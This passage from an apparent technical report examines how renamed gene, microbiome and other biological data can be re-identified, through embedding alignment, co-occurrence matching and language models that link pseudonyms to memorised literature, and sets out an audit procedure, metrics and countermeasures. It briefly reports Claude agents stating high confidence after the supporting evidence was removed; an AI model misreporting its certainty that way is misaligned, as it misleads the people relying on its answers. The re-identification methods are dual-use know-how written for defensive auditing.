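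Jha and colleagues trained the program on two separate sets of a million passages, then translated test vectors in batches of 8,192 and checked whether each one landed nearest to its true counterpart. Between five text models, it did so 82% to 100% of the time. Three of the models share the same architecture, and their vectors already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. For the other pairs, untranslated vectors matched about 0% of the time, so those results are evidence that geometry alone can be enough to match vectors. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, accuracy for those pairs ranged from 1% to 60%.

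The vec2vec paper reports the best of several training runs because the method is unstable. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) instead averaged over several random starts. On the same collection of passages, vec2vec scored 0.41, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million vectors from the first model, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. An embedding of 20,000 genes and nothing else could be too small.

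*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) avoids most of these problems with a simpler method. It sorts each set of vectors into 20 clusters and matches the cluster centres by how similar they are to one another. With so few centres, finding a good matching takes seconds. The method uses the matched centres as anchors for everything else, and it repeats the procedure 30 times to average out bad matchings. It needed only 60,000 passages and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. Its accuracy was between 96% and 100%, and Schnaus and colleagues measured 0.0003 for the method on their scale. An attacker might similarly match broad groups of genes first, such as those for immunity or for building proteins, and then look for individual names within each group.

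Alignment is much less precise when the two datasets contain different kinds of data. Schnaus and colleagues aligned image models with text models without using any captioned images, and their own method scored 0.154 on average. If an attack on 20,000 genes did equally well, about 3,000 wrong names would rank above the right one. That could suggest a gene's general area of biology but would not identify the gene.

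Other researchers have applied the idea to people. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that, without any matched pairs, rotations could translate between embeddings of brain scans from different people looking at natural images. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love treat learning itself as aligning systems of concepts by the relations within each.

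None of these studies aligned renamed genes. The translation studies aligned words, while vec2vec and mini-vec2vec aligned passages. The rest aligned images, brain scans or concepts. Genes are closest to words, since both come from a fairly fixed list in which most entries have one right match. Dar points out that passages lack this advantage.

### Ordinary words as anchors

Renamed text is much easier to attack than a renamed table of gene pairs, because replacing the gene names leaves words such as "kidney", "membrane" and "inherited" unchanged, and those words mean the same in any other collection of English biology text. The attacker can train an embedding on each collection, use the thousands of shared words as anchors, and calculate W in one step. Søgaard and colleagues raised the accuracy for Greek from 0.1% to 43% using only the words spelled identically in Greek and English, whereas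 two collections of English biology papers share almost their whole vocabulary.

An attacker can work from co-occurrence counts without an embedding. In a table that counts how often each pseudonym appears near each ordinary word, the rows are pseudonyms but the columns are readable. The attacker can therefore compare each row with the rows for named genes, just as they could compare expression profiles if the tissues kept their labels. In a table of gene pairs, both the rows and the columns are pseudonyms, so the attacker must work them out together.

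### A sentence that identifies its gene

Sometimes a single sentence is enough:

"L2WQ9V is a chloride channel, and the loss of the phenylalanine at position 508 is the most common cause of cystic fibrosis."

A geneticist would recognise CFTR immediately, and a language model trained on medical papers very probably would too. Replacing "cystic fibrosis" with a pseudonym would not help much, because the chloride channel and the phenylalanine at position 508 still point to CFTR. Deleting the mutation as well leaves "L2WQ9V is a chloride channel", which fits dozens of human proteins. These changes also remove most of what the sentence could teach a model about the gene.

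Per-document renaming helps only against clues spread over several documents. Suppose three documents each contain an independent fact about the same gene, and each fact fits only one gene in 30. Any one fact leaves about 670 candidates out of 20,000. Under global renaming, the gene has the same pseudonym in all three documents, so a reader can combine the facts. We would then expect only about 0.7 wrong genes (20,000 / 30³) to fit all three by chance.

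### Organisms found together

Microbiome studies sequence the DNA in each sample and produce a table estimating how much of it comes from each organism. Two species co-occur when both appear in the same sample. Giving each species the same new name in every sample changes neither the estimated amounts nor which species co-occur.

Much of the co-occurrence between species comes from shared habitat. Suppose a study has 100 gut samples and 100 skin samples. Two species each appear in half of the gut samples, independently of each other, and never on skin. They appear together in 25 samples, while chance would predict 50 × 50 / 200 = 12.5, so their PMI is 1. Within the gut samples alone, chance predicts 25 and the PMI is 0. The high value in the full table reflects the species' shared habitat and doesn't show that they interact. Such a value is good evidence of a species' role but does little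 to identify the species by name.

Fields that describe the host or habitat can narrow the possible identities much further. If a renamed bacterium makes up most of the DNA in many human stomach samples and is rare elsewhere, it is probably *Helicobacter pylori*. If the host field is "pea aphid" and one bacterium dominates nearly every sample, it is almost certainly *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives inside aphid cells and supplies nutrients missing from their diet. The host's name therefore needs a pseudonym too, although a bacterium found in every member of one host species and nowhere else will still look like a close partner of that host.

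Most species aren't so distinctive. Presence or absence at six body sites allows only 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so in a study of 1,000 species, an average of at least 15 must share each pattern. The amount of each species in a sample adds information but is harder to reproduce.

Co-occurrence probably varies too much between studies to identify most species. Laboratories extract DNA in different ways, and some methods miss bacteria with tough cell walls. Diet, age, antibiotics and geography change which species are present, and rare species are absent from most samples. The measurements are usually shares of a total, so when one species multiplies, the shares of the others fall even if their numbers haven't changed. This can make unrelated species appear to avoid one another. Søgaard and colleagues got near-zero scores across different kinds of text, which is a reason to expect similar trouble between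 studies of different populations. An attacker could probably recover a species' habitat and some of the species often found with it, and could name a few dominant or highly specialised species.

As with expression tables, these difficulties disappear if the attacker can find the original data in a public archive. The row labels can also expose names, because some analysis programs label each organism with an unkeyed hash of a short stretch of its DNA. If that stretch is in a public database, the label is no safer than an ordinary hash of a gene symbol.

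## What a language model learns from renamed data

A language model trained from scratch on a globally renamed corpus should learn the same biology as one trained on the original text, apart from whatever the spelling of the names reveals. It can learn that K4VZ9Q builds up after DNA damage, just as the model trained on the original text learns this about TP53. This equivalence is exact under certain conditions, but real corpora often don't meet them. It also doesn't apply to a model that already knows the original names, since such a model may be able to work out which gene a pseudonym stands for.

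### The invariance argument

A tokenizer gives each piece of text a number, and the model uses that number to select a row in a table of vectors. The rows start out random and change during training. If every gene name is a single token, TP53 might be token 17 in the original corpus, and its replacement, K4VZ9Q, might be token 4,052 in the renamed one. In both cases the model receives only the number and can't see how the name is spelled.

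Let C be the original corpus and π a one-to-one mapping from names to pseudonyms, so that π(C) is the renamed corpus. Let θ be all the numbers that make up the model. Let Pθ be the same model with the rows of its token tables rearranged, so that each pseudonym gets the row that belonged to its name. Then

loss(Pθ, π(C)) = loss(θ, C),

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts the text. The two sides are equal because they involve the same vectors in the same order.

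Standard training methods update every row by the same rule. Two models that start as θ and Pθ therefore still match after every step, if they see the documents in the same order. Because the rows start as independent random draws from one distribution, Pθ is as likely a starting point as θ. Training on the renamed corpus therefore produces the same models with the same probabilities, except for their labels.

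If the original model answers 70% of questions about genes correctly, the renamed model should do equally well on average when the questions are renamed with the same mapping. The renamed model can't answer questions that use the real names, because those names weren't in its training data. Neither model is guaranteed to learn much biology.

In practice, renaming is seldom one-to-one, because a synonym list maps TP53, p53 and P04637 to the same pseudonym. This probably helps the model, which would otherwise have to discover from the text that the three names belong together.

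### What the spelling was worth

Most tokenizers split rare names into pieces, which breaks the first condition. BRCA1 and BRCA2 may share their opening pieces, so a model can apply some of what it learns about one gene to the other. Random strings share pieces only by accident, and the model has to learn to ignore these overlaps. Giving each pseudonym its own reserved token removes the accidental overlaps but doesn't restore the useful ones.

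A recent benchmark gives some idea of how much the names contribute. In *When gene summaries reveal the answers*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a text model to turn gene descriptions into embeddings, then trained a simple classifier to predict each gene's Gene Ontology (GO) terms from the embeddings. They scored the predictions by AUROC, calculated separately for each gene, where 0.5 is chance. The baseline ignores the gene and ranks terms by how common they are.

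| Publications linked to the gene | Symbol alone | Description with names | Description without names | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.814 | 0.861 |
| 1–10 | 0.843 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.808 |
| 11–100 | 0.844 | 0.913 | 0.907 | 0.793 |
| 101–1,000 | 0.848 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.783 |
| Over 1,000 | 0.849 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.768 |

For genes with more than ten publications, removing the names from the description made almost no difference. For genes with no publications, the symbol alone did nearly as well as the full description. The text model's training data presumably contained little about these genes, so much of the symbol's value probably came from its spelling. The symbol OR5A1, for example, marks a gene as an olfactory receptor.

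The symbol's lead over the baseline was also large (0.081) for the most studied genes, but the model's memory of the literature is a more likely explanation for that lead. Renaming therefore seems to reduce a new model's performance most on obscure genes whose symbols indicate a family, unless other data reveal the family.

Wu and colleagues warn that their program scored ties between GO terms incorrectly. They no longer have the original predictions, so they can't say how much correcting the error would change the GO scores. Small differences in the table are therefore not very reliable.

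### Documents that keep their names

The argument also fails if the renaming misses some documents. The model then learns one vector for TP53 from the missed documents and another for K4VZ9Q from the rest. The two tokens appear in similar contexts, so their vectors will tend to be similar. Both vectors are in the same space, so an attacker can look for the named gene nearest to K4VZ9Q without first aligning the model's embedding with a separate embedding of named genes.

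A model can learn the link between an identifier and the original name directly from a single sentence, such as "K4VZ9Q (also known as p53)", and may repeat it when asked. Gene recognisers miss about a fifth of names, so a large renamed corpus would give the model many chances to learn such links.

### New names in every document

The argument fails under per-document renaming, because the same name gets a different pseudonym in each document. A model can still learn how genes behave in general and how to follow an unfamiliar identifier through a passage, but it usually can't connect records about the same gene from different documents.

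An extreme version of this has been built and studied. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained models that receive new random vectors for every token in each training sequence, including the tokens for ordinary letters and words. Within a sequence, a token keeps the same vector. They define such a model by the equation

p(x₁, ..., xₙ) = p(π(x₁), ..., π(xₙ)) for every π,

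where p is the probability the model gives to a sequence and π is any one-to-one exchange of tokens. The model must therefore find "a big banana" exactly as likely as "e cop cekeke". This is a stronger condition than the invariance argument, which compares two separately trained models. Each of those models can still remember what it learned about its own tokens.

The models predicted renamed data surprisingly well. With individual characters as tokens, perplexity reached 3.38 after 511 characters, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. The model trained on renamed data inferred each character's role from the pattern of repetitions.

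Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model had in effect identified the characters. They trained a small additional network to predict the real character behind each token from the model's internal state. On text in a substitution cipher, this network recovered the key with 99.6% precision by the end of a passage. They had trained it on text with its real letters, so it served as the named reference.

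A model can therefore identify the entities in a long enough document even under per-document renaming. But genes are much harder to identify than letters. There were only 128 possible characters, and common ones appear dozens of times in a passage, whereas a typical paper mentions only a few of the 20,000 human genes. Huang and colleagues prove that the context needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, their model caught up with the ordinary one much more slowly.

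### Gene models that already use opaque tokens

Some biological models use opaque identifiers by design. Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from measurements of single cells, give each gene its own token. Geneformer reads a cell as a list of genes ordered by their relative activity, and learns to fill in genes hidden from the list. According to the invariance argument, replacing its gene dictionary with random tokens before training would change nothing. Tests of what Geneformer has learned about genes therefore also show what a model can learn from renamed expression data.

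Researchers commonly get a gene's embedding from such a model in one of two ways. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) takes the gene's vector directly from the token table. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) instead runs cells through the model and averages the gene's internal vectors across them, so the result can differ between tissues.

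In their benchmark, GeneProv, Wu and colleagues used Geneformer's token table. The table below compares it with other models on all genes, using the same kind of score as before. The "other properties" are eleven measures that don't come from GO, such as whether cells can survive without a gene and where in the cell its protein is found. Two genes are co-essential if the same cell lines tend to depend on both. The descriptions exclude summaries that a program generated from GO.

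| Model or input | Learned from | GO terms | Other properties | Co-essential partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | Single-cell expression | 0.731 | 0.746 | 0.590 |
| GB.Cell-100M | Single-cell expression | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.578 |
| ESM2-650M | Protein sequences | 0.860 | 0.729 | 0.585 |
| GB.Protein-16B | Protein sequences | 0.857 | 0.719 | 0.616 |
| Description with names | Text | 0.908 | 0.722 | 0.587 |
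| Description without names | Text | 0.888 | 0.729 | 0.587 |
| Symbol alone | Text | 0.848 | 0.676 | 0.566 |

On properties outside GO, Geneformer did better than the protein models and the text descriptions in the table, although its gene tokens began with no information. Some of this advantage comes from the choice of properties, since two of the eleven measure how specific a gene's expression is to certain tissues, which suits a model trained on expression.

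Geneformer scored 0.731 on GO terms, below the 0.796 of the baseline that ignores the gene. This is weak evidence about how much information about genes Geneformer's embeddings contain, because the classifier would have scored higher by ignoring the embedding and learning which terms are common. The choice of classifier also made a large difference elsewhere in the benchmark. When the input was a list of a gene's earlier annotations, a linear classifier scored 0.493 and a small neural network scored 0.889.

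Geneformer's tokens perform well in the task they were made for. *Large-Scale Benchmarking of Gene and Expression Encoding Strategies for Single-Cell Foundation Models* compared gene vectors learned from scratch with vectors from ESM-2, a protein sequence model, by training eight versions of a cell model on 10 million cells. The vectors learned from scratch did 29% better on average. The tests covered cell-level tasks, such as classifying cells and correcting for differences between laboratories, so they don't show which vectors contain more information about gene function.

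Expression data can still contain evidence of which family a gene belongs to after renaming removes the root that the family's names shared. *SIGEL* learned gene embeddings from a map of where each gene was active in a slice of human brain tissue. In the embeddings, members of the same gene family clustered together, and two related families of immune genes were closer to each other than to the keratins.

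### How far text is ahead

Text embeddings lead on GO terms partly because the text contains the answers. The US gene database fills gaps in its summaries with sentences that a program writes from GO annotations. Wu and colleagues found such sentences for 6,172 of 19,256 human genes. Removing them from one widely used set of descriptions lowered the GO score from 0.883 to 0.849. For genes with one to ten publications, the score fell from 0.897 to 0.819.

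Even the text in the table above isn't independent of GO. It includes descriptions from UniProt, whose curators also assigned 24% of the manual human GO annotations. For genes with one to ten publications, UniProt descriptions scored 0.905, almost the same as the 0.909 for the generated summaries they replaced, although the descriptions rarely used the exact GO terms.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer contrary evidence in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*. They found that text embeddings performed about as well on functional categories added after the sentences used in the descriptions were published as on older categories. But a description of a gene's known functions can help predict the next one without mentioning it. In a similar test by Wu and colleagues, none of the generated summaries named the function to be predicted,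 yet removing them lowered the score by 0.024.

Network embeddings are a better comparison for renamed data because many methods treat the names as arbitrary labels. For example, *BERTwalk for integrating gene networks to predict gene- to pathway-level properties* takes random walks through a network and treats each walk as a sentence whose words are genes. Renaming the nodes would relabel the words without changing their order.

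*Benchmarking gene embeddings from sequence, expression, network, and text models* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 embeddings. Text embeddings did best overall, but network embeddings performed about as well on most tasks with far less training data. The type of data mattered more than the method. Wu and colleagues reran their code in a test on GO annotations added after March 2024 and got scores of 0.776 for Mashup, a network embedding, and 0.774 for a text embedding. A model can evidently predict a good deal about a gene's function from its relations alone.

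Even so, networks aren't independent of human writing. Brechtmann, Bechtler and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings*, found that text embeddings and embeddings of interactions from small-scale experiments predicted curated gene lists best, but predicted signals from genome-wide studies no better than other data did. These embeddings also favoured well-studied genes. The same bias probably explains some of the success of network embeddings, and renaming doesn't remove it.

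Bacteria are an example with less of this bias, since the order of genes on a chromosome doesn't depend on anyone's interests. *Deciphering microbial gene function using natural language processing* learned embeddings from the genes found near one another in microbial genomes, then used them to assign genes to ten functional categories. The categories came from a catalogue compiled by people, but most of the evidence used to predict them was genomic. The paper tested the classifier on major groups of microbes absent from its training data. For most categories, the area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.56 and 0.97.

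A model can get such information from an opaque token only if it has trained on that token. In *Guidance for high-quality functional gene embeddings from large language models*, Huang, Hou and colleagues found weak biological organisation in embeddings that general language models produced from gene identifiers alone. Good embeddings needed text about what the genes do. An opaque token such as K4VZ9Q would be just as uninformative to a model that hadn't trained on the renamed corpus.

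### Training without names

The most thorough test of replacing names in a training corpus used general text rather than biological text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that relies on the documents it is given and remembers few facts. They replaced the names of people, places, organisations, products and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, but kept numbers and dates.

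This was per-document renaming. "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually got different placeholders even in the same document, because the software didn't link names for the same person. A manual check of 50 documents suggested that the software caught about 87% of names.

The researchers trained pairs of models with the same architecture, amount of data and settings, one on the original text and the other on the renamed text. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and the training sets had 2.5 to 20 billion tokens, drawn mainly from Wikipedia, news and web pages. Because these training sets were small, they also trained each model on examples from each benchmark before testing it.

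The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the closed-book test, the model answered factual questions without any supporting text. The commonsense tests cover everyday and physical reasoning.

| Training | Closed-book accuracy (%) | Commonsense accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 34.1 | 55.6 |
| Original text with random tokens masked | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Original text, then renamed text | 28.5 | 58.9 |
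| Half of recognised names replaced | 20.9 | 55.9 |
| Three quarters replaced | 9.0 | 58.4 |
| All recognised names replaced | 2.9 | 60.8 |

Closed-book accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced more names. If the software recognised 87% of names, replacing half of those left about 57% of all names in the text, and the model kept 61% of the original accuracy. Replacing three quarters of the recognised names left about 35% of all names and 26% of the accuracy. Replacing all the recognised names left 13% of all names and 9% of the accuracy. The names the software missed therefore didn't allow the model to recover most of the facts, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, those names tended to be rare.

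The 2.9% score is weak evidence that the facts are missing, because the researchers replaced the names in the test questions too. Without more information, nobody can say where PERSON74 was born, so even a model that had memorised every birthplace would fail. One row of the results also lists 2.9% for questions that keep the real names, which would be much stronger evidence. But in the accompanying text, the researchers discuss only the other scores in that row and don't explain how they obtained this one.

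Training an ordinary model further on renamed text removed little of its knowledge. Its closed-book accuracy fell from 34.1% to 28.5%, about the same accuracy as a model trained from scratch with random tokens masked. Further training on pseudonyms is therefore unlikely to make a model forget gene names it has already learned from the biomedical literature, so keeping the names out requires renaming the training data from the start.

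Cohen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify entities from the models' internal states. It was right 52.1% of the time for the renamed model and 78.4% for the ordinary one. This suggests that the renamed model encodes less about identity, but we can't tell how much it still encodes because the paper doesn't report how many entities the classifier had to choose from. With two equally common options, 52.1% would be close to chance, but with a thousand, it would mean that the renamed model's internal states still distinguish many entities.

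### Better use of evidence, or a helpful marker

The renamed models did better than the ordinary ones when they were given text. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the ordinary model scored 35.7 and the renamed one 44.9 when a search program supplied passages from Wikipedia. The renamed model also declined to answer more often, and its confidence better predicted whether its answers were correct.

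Cohen and colleagues conclude that removing names during training teaches a model to rely on evidence. The placeholders may also have helped more directly, because they mark every name in a passage and its type, information the ordinary model did not receive. The answer to a factual question is often a name, so if the question asks who did something, the model can focus on the PERSON placeholders.

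Another of their comparisons makes this explanation more plausible. They trained a model on text in which they had swapped each name for a random name of the same type. This also breaks the link between names and facts, but the model scored only 38.1 on Natural Questions. The comparison isn't decisive, because the swapped text contained false statements, which could themselves have lowered the score. Marking the names in the ordinary model's inputs, without replacing them, would test the explanation directly.

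These experiments don't contradict the invariance argument, because they didn't use global renaming. The argument predicts that if every entity had kept one placeholder throughout the corpus and the test questions, the model would have scored about 34% without supporting text, minus whatever the spelling of the names had contributed. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, even on general text, although biological training sets usually need global renaming.

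### Can a model put the names back?

The invariance argument assumes that training starts from random weights. A model already trained on the literature may, while training on renamed data, match that data to what it learned from the literature, even without instructions to do so.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this with cities. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos codes such as "City 50337", then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction between each coded city and known ones. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just guess a near neighbour. They also added noise to the distances, in case the model had memorised the exact figures. No document named a coded city, so the model could identify one only by combining facts from many documents.

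The researchers repeated the training ten times with different codes, using 5,045 examples per city. They then asked the model which city a code stood for, without letting it see the training examples or write out any reasoning. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, so it had connected the code to what it already knew about the city.

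GPT-3.5's knowledge of the locations was imprecise. Its distance estimates were off by an average of 283 km for distant cities, and by more for cities closer than 2,000 km. GPT-4's error was about 180 km, and it also did better on the questions about the hidden cities. It outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Newer models may do better still, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

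Results on the other tasks were mixed. From pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write down a simple hidden function, such as x + 14, but it had trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It did poorly when each example came from one of two unnamed functions, though it still beat the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues considered the ability too unreliable for models of the time to use in situations that matter for safety.

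Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked much worse than training on them. The prompted model essentially failed to identify the cities. This result doesn't show that a prompt is safe, because the researchers didn't let the model reason step by step, which current reasoning models would do by default.

The city experiment was also easier than identifying genes in a fully renamed dataset, because the known cities kept their names and served as anchors. If codes replaced all the city names, the model would have only the distances between unknown points and would have to match their arrangement to a remembered map. That task resembles aligning two embeddings without anchors.

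### What later studies found

Research since then has mostly looked at behaviour instead of hidden identities. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. Models trained to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure, although the training data contained no such statement. A model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds also behaved in other ways as though it were living in the nineteenth century. Both results suggest that a model can infer something general from narrow examples.

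*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is closer to re-identification. It tests whether a model can use facts from earlier training to explain examples it is given later. A gene model would need the same ability to match the relations of K4VZ9Q to the facts about TP53 in its earlier training data.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) looked for the cause of such inferences. In experiments on risky and safe behaviour, a small change to a single layer of the model was enough to produce them. The model appeared to have learned a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal state that pushes its output in one direction. If something similar happens with hidden identities, training might simply push the model towards its existing representation of Paris whenever the code appears.

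It is unclear whether this would work for thousands of genes at once. Each pseudonym would need its own push towards a distinct representation of the gene it replaces. The model plausibly has such a representation for TP53, but is much less likely to have one for a gene with almost no literature.

### An experiment with genes

Apparently, no one has published an experiment that trains a language model on renamed gene relations and then tests whether it can recover the names. The city results don't show whether it could, because models' training data contains far more about Paris than about most proteins, and five targets are much easier to distinguish than 20,000.

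If some names remain, the main obstacle may be recalling the partners of thousands of proteins and combining them during training, rather than the number of facts. In the 2018 BioGRID network, a human protein had about 33 partners on average. If the model learns that a pseudonym interacts with a named protein of average degree, and it has memorized that protein's partners, the list of candidates falls from 20,000 to about 33. A few more named partners could identify the gene.

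The following experiment would measure how often this happens:

1. Choose an open model and 400 human genes, half of them famous and half obscure. Check with real names which interactions and expression patterns the model remembers.
2. Write each relation as a separate short document, such as "K4VZ9Q binds MDM2". Use measurements only, without sentences from papers, and give each pseudonym a reserved token.
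3. Prepare three versions of the data. In the first, only the 400 genes have pseudonyms. In the second, all genes have them but tissues keep their names. In the third, tissues have pseudonyms as well.
4. Prepare a control for each version by randomly reassigning the relations while keeping each gene's number of partners and its overall level of expression.
5. Train the model on each version several times, with a new mapping each time.
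6. Ask for the gene behind each pseudonym and record where the right answer ranks among all 20,000 symbols. Ask separately what the gene does, without requesting a name.
7. Run ordinary matching programs on the same data, using a public network and expression atlas as references.

Random guessing would rank the right gene first only 0.005% of the time, but a model might name TP53 for every pseudonym and occasionally be right, which the control would reveal. Treutlein and colleagues used a similar check, scoring each answer against questions about other codes.

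The matching programs show how many names a determined attacker could recover from the data. If they recovered 60% of the names and the model recovered 1%, training a model on the data would add little to the risk of publishing them. If the model also named the famous genes correctly when every gene and tissue had a pseudonym, pseudonyms would do little to protect those genes from any model trained on the literature. A model that described functions correctly but couldn't name the genes would have learned the biology without undoing the renaming.

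## Auditing a renamed dataset and reducing recovery

Whoever renames a dataset knows which name belongs to each pseudonym, so they can attack the data before release and count the names they recover. The count depends on which attacker they imitate and what other data that attacker has for comparison.

| Who might recover the names | Named reference |
|---|---|
| A language model under test, without tools | Its memory of the literature |
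| An agent with web access | Its memory, conversion tables, public networks and atlases |
| An outside researcher | The same public sources, and perhaps the original study |
| A collaborator | The original files, or part of the mapping |
| A model trained from scratch on the renamed data | None |

Auditors need to consider only the first of these attackers when the dataset is used to test a model without web access, but a dataset that anyone can download has to withstand all of them.

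### An audit procedure

1. Split the renamed genes at random into two groups. Use the first group for anchors and for tuning the attacks, and score the attacks only on the second.
2. Search every field for leftover names, accession numbers, sequences and exact values that public databases list.
3. Run one simple attack for each kind of relation. Match the interactions to a public network, the expression profiles to an atlas, and the co-occurrence counts to those of a named collection.
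4. Combine the attacks by adding up their evidence for each possible name.
5. Give a current language model everything the dataset contains about one pseudonym. Ask for its ten likeliest names, with a probability for each. In a separate session, ask what the gene does, without requesting a name.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on a control version with the relations shuffled among the genes.
7. Report the results separately for famous and obscure genes, for example those with more and fewer than 100 publications.

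The auditor should run the attacks with no anchors, then with ten, then with 100, because a small increase in anchors can take graph matching from recovering a few names to recovering most of the network. *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014) instead uses known names as training data, teaching a program to recognise correct matches from pairs of nodes that are known to match. The aim was to test new anonymisation schemes with little effort.

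For step 4, let e_t be how well pseudonym x and name g agree in data type t. The combined score is

score(x, g) = Σ log (P(e_t | x is g) / P(e_t | x is not g)), summed over all t.

The auditor can estimate both probabilities from the tuning genes. The formula treats the data types as independent, so it overstates the evidence when, for example, two of them draw on the same papers.

The language model in step 5 can find clues that a string search misses. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that anonymise text about people, scores each tool by what an attacker can still identify. Most tools did well on plainly written identifiers. When the text gave names or addresses less directly, tools that rely on recognising names often missed them, while tools based on language models did better. A phrase such as "the rod opsin gene" is the equivalent indirect form for a gene.

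### What to measure

Top-k recovery is the share of pseudonyms whose correct name is among the attacker's k best guesses. With 20,000 candidate names, random guessing gives a top-1 recovery of 0.005% and a top-10 recovery of 0.05%. If the attacker knows which 1,000 genes are in the dataset, these figures rise to 0.1% and 1%, so the report has to state the number of candidates.

The size of the anonymity set shows how close an attacker came when the first guess was wrong. Real evidence seldom leaves a group of equally likely genes, so the auditor can use an effective size,

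2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and p is the probability that the attack gives to each name. If one name has a probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each, H is 1.5 bits and the effective size is 2.8. The median across genes is useful, but so is the smallest tenth, because an average can hide a few exposed genes.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated attacker is right about 80% of the time when 80% confident, and can therefore tell which guesses to act on. A language model's stated confidence needs checking against the true mapping. In Zhang and Li's tests with real gene names, the Claude agents reported a mean confidence of 90 out of 100 on the original data, and still reported 69 after the researchers removed the evidence for any answer.

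The auditor should score role recovery separately, for example as the share of genes that the attacker assigns to the right functional or disease class. The baseline is the score from always choosing the most common class. An attacker who recovers a gene's name can look up its role, so the auditor should also calculate this score for only the genes whose names the attacker got wrong.

A model can get a high role score without recognizing any names. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) lists each cell's genes in order of activity and asks a model to identify the cell's type. The researchers replaced each gene name with a fixed hash. The names had contributed moderately to performance, but the model could still use the similarity between lists, since cells of one type tend to have the same genes in a similar order.

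No single number covers everything an audit should measure. In *Using Metrics Suites to Improve the Measurement of Privacy in Graphs*, Zhao and Wagner (2019) examined 26 privacy measures for graphs and recommended using several together. One of their criteria was whether a measure indicates less privacy when the attacker is stronger.

### An example with 1,000 genes

The figures below are invented. An attacker tries to name 1,000 renamed genes, 100 of them famous, choosing each name from all 20,000 human genes. The attacker also assigns each gene to one of ten functional classes, the most common of which contains 20% of the genes.

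| | Famous (100) | Obscure (900) | All (1,000) | Baseline for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name ranked first | 24 | 16 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Right name in the top ten | 45 | 75 | 120 | 0.5 |
| Median effective anonymity set | 8 | 300 | 260 | 20,000 |
| Guesses with at least 80% confidence | 20 (17 right) | 5 (3 right) | 25 (20 right) | – |
| Right functional class | 80 | 630 | 710 | 200 |

Top-1 recovery is only 4%, although that is 800 times chance. Role recovery is 71%. Even if all 40 correctly named genes are in the right class, the attacker has also found the right class for 670 of the other 960, or 70%.

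The overall naming rate of 4% is misleading for a test of whether a model uses its data, because the attacker named 24% of the famous genes, for which memory helps most. If the attacker was the model under test, the researchers should report its score with and without questions about the genes it recognised. The high role recovery is good news if the score on the shuffled control is close to the baseline, because it means the data contain enough information for a model to work out what most of the genes do.

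For a training set without human language, the 71% matters more, because it means a model can still learn a good deal of biology from the dataset. The 40 names are a concern only if someone with a named reference will work with the model or the data. This purpose also calls for checking whether each gene's number of publications can be predicted well from the renamed data. If it can, the data still reflect which genes people chose to study.

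A company that wants to hide which genes it is working on should treat the same result as a failure, because an attacker who acts only on the 25 confident guesses will be right 20 times.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

| Countermeasure | Recovery route it blocks | Scientific use it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Per-document renaming | Graph and co-occurrence matching, and clues spread over several records | Learning what a particular gene does |
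| Binning or normalising measurements | Looking up exact values | Detecting small differences |
| Removing revealing features | Looking up those features | Any analysis that uses them |
| Deleting or adding edges | Graph matching | Tracing pathways and predicting interactions |
| k-degree anonymity | Recognition by number of partners | Studying hubs |
| Differential privacy for graphs | Learning whether a given edge exists, and graph matching at very strong settings | Most analysis of individual genes in the network |
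| Merging genes into families | Naming one member of a family | Comparing members of a family |
| Withholding a data type | Every attack that uses it | Every question that needs it |

Per-document renaming is effective but drastic, because it breaks the links between records about the same gene. A milder version gives each gene one pseudonym in the interaction graph and an unrelated one in the expression table. Each dataset stays intact, but neither an attacker nor a model can easily join the two.

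Cuccarese's protocol includes normalising, which puts values on a common scale but leaves the genes in the same order, and binning, which replaces exact values with ranges. Binning does little to hide genes with extreme values. In colorectal cancer, a bin for genes mutated in more than 30% of tumours would hold only a handful, including APC, TP53 and KRAS. Wider bins also lose more detail. If each bin covers a doubling in expression, most changes of 20% disappear. There seem to be no published measurements of how these steps affect both recovery and accuracy on gene tables.

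An auditor can use the audit to help decide which features to remove. The auditor drops one column at a time, reruns the combined attack, and records how much name recovery and role recovery each fall. A column such as pLI, which a public database lists by gene, may contribute a lot to name recovery and little to role recovery.

### Deleting and adding edges

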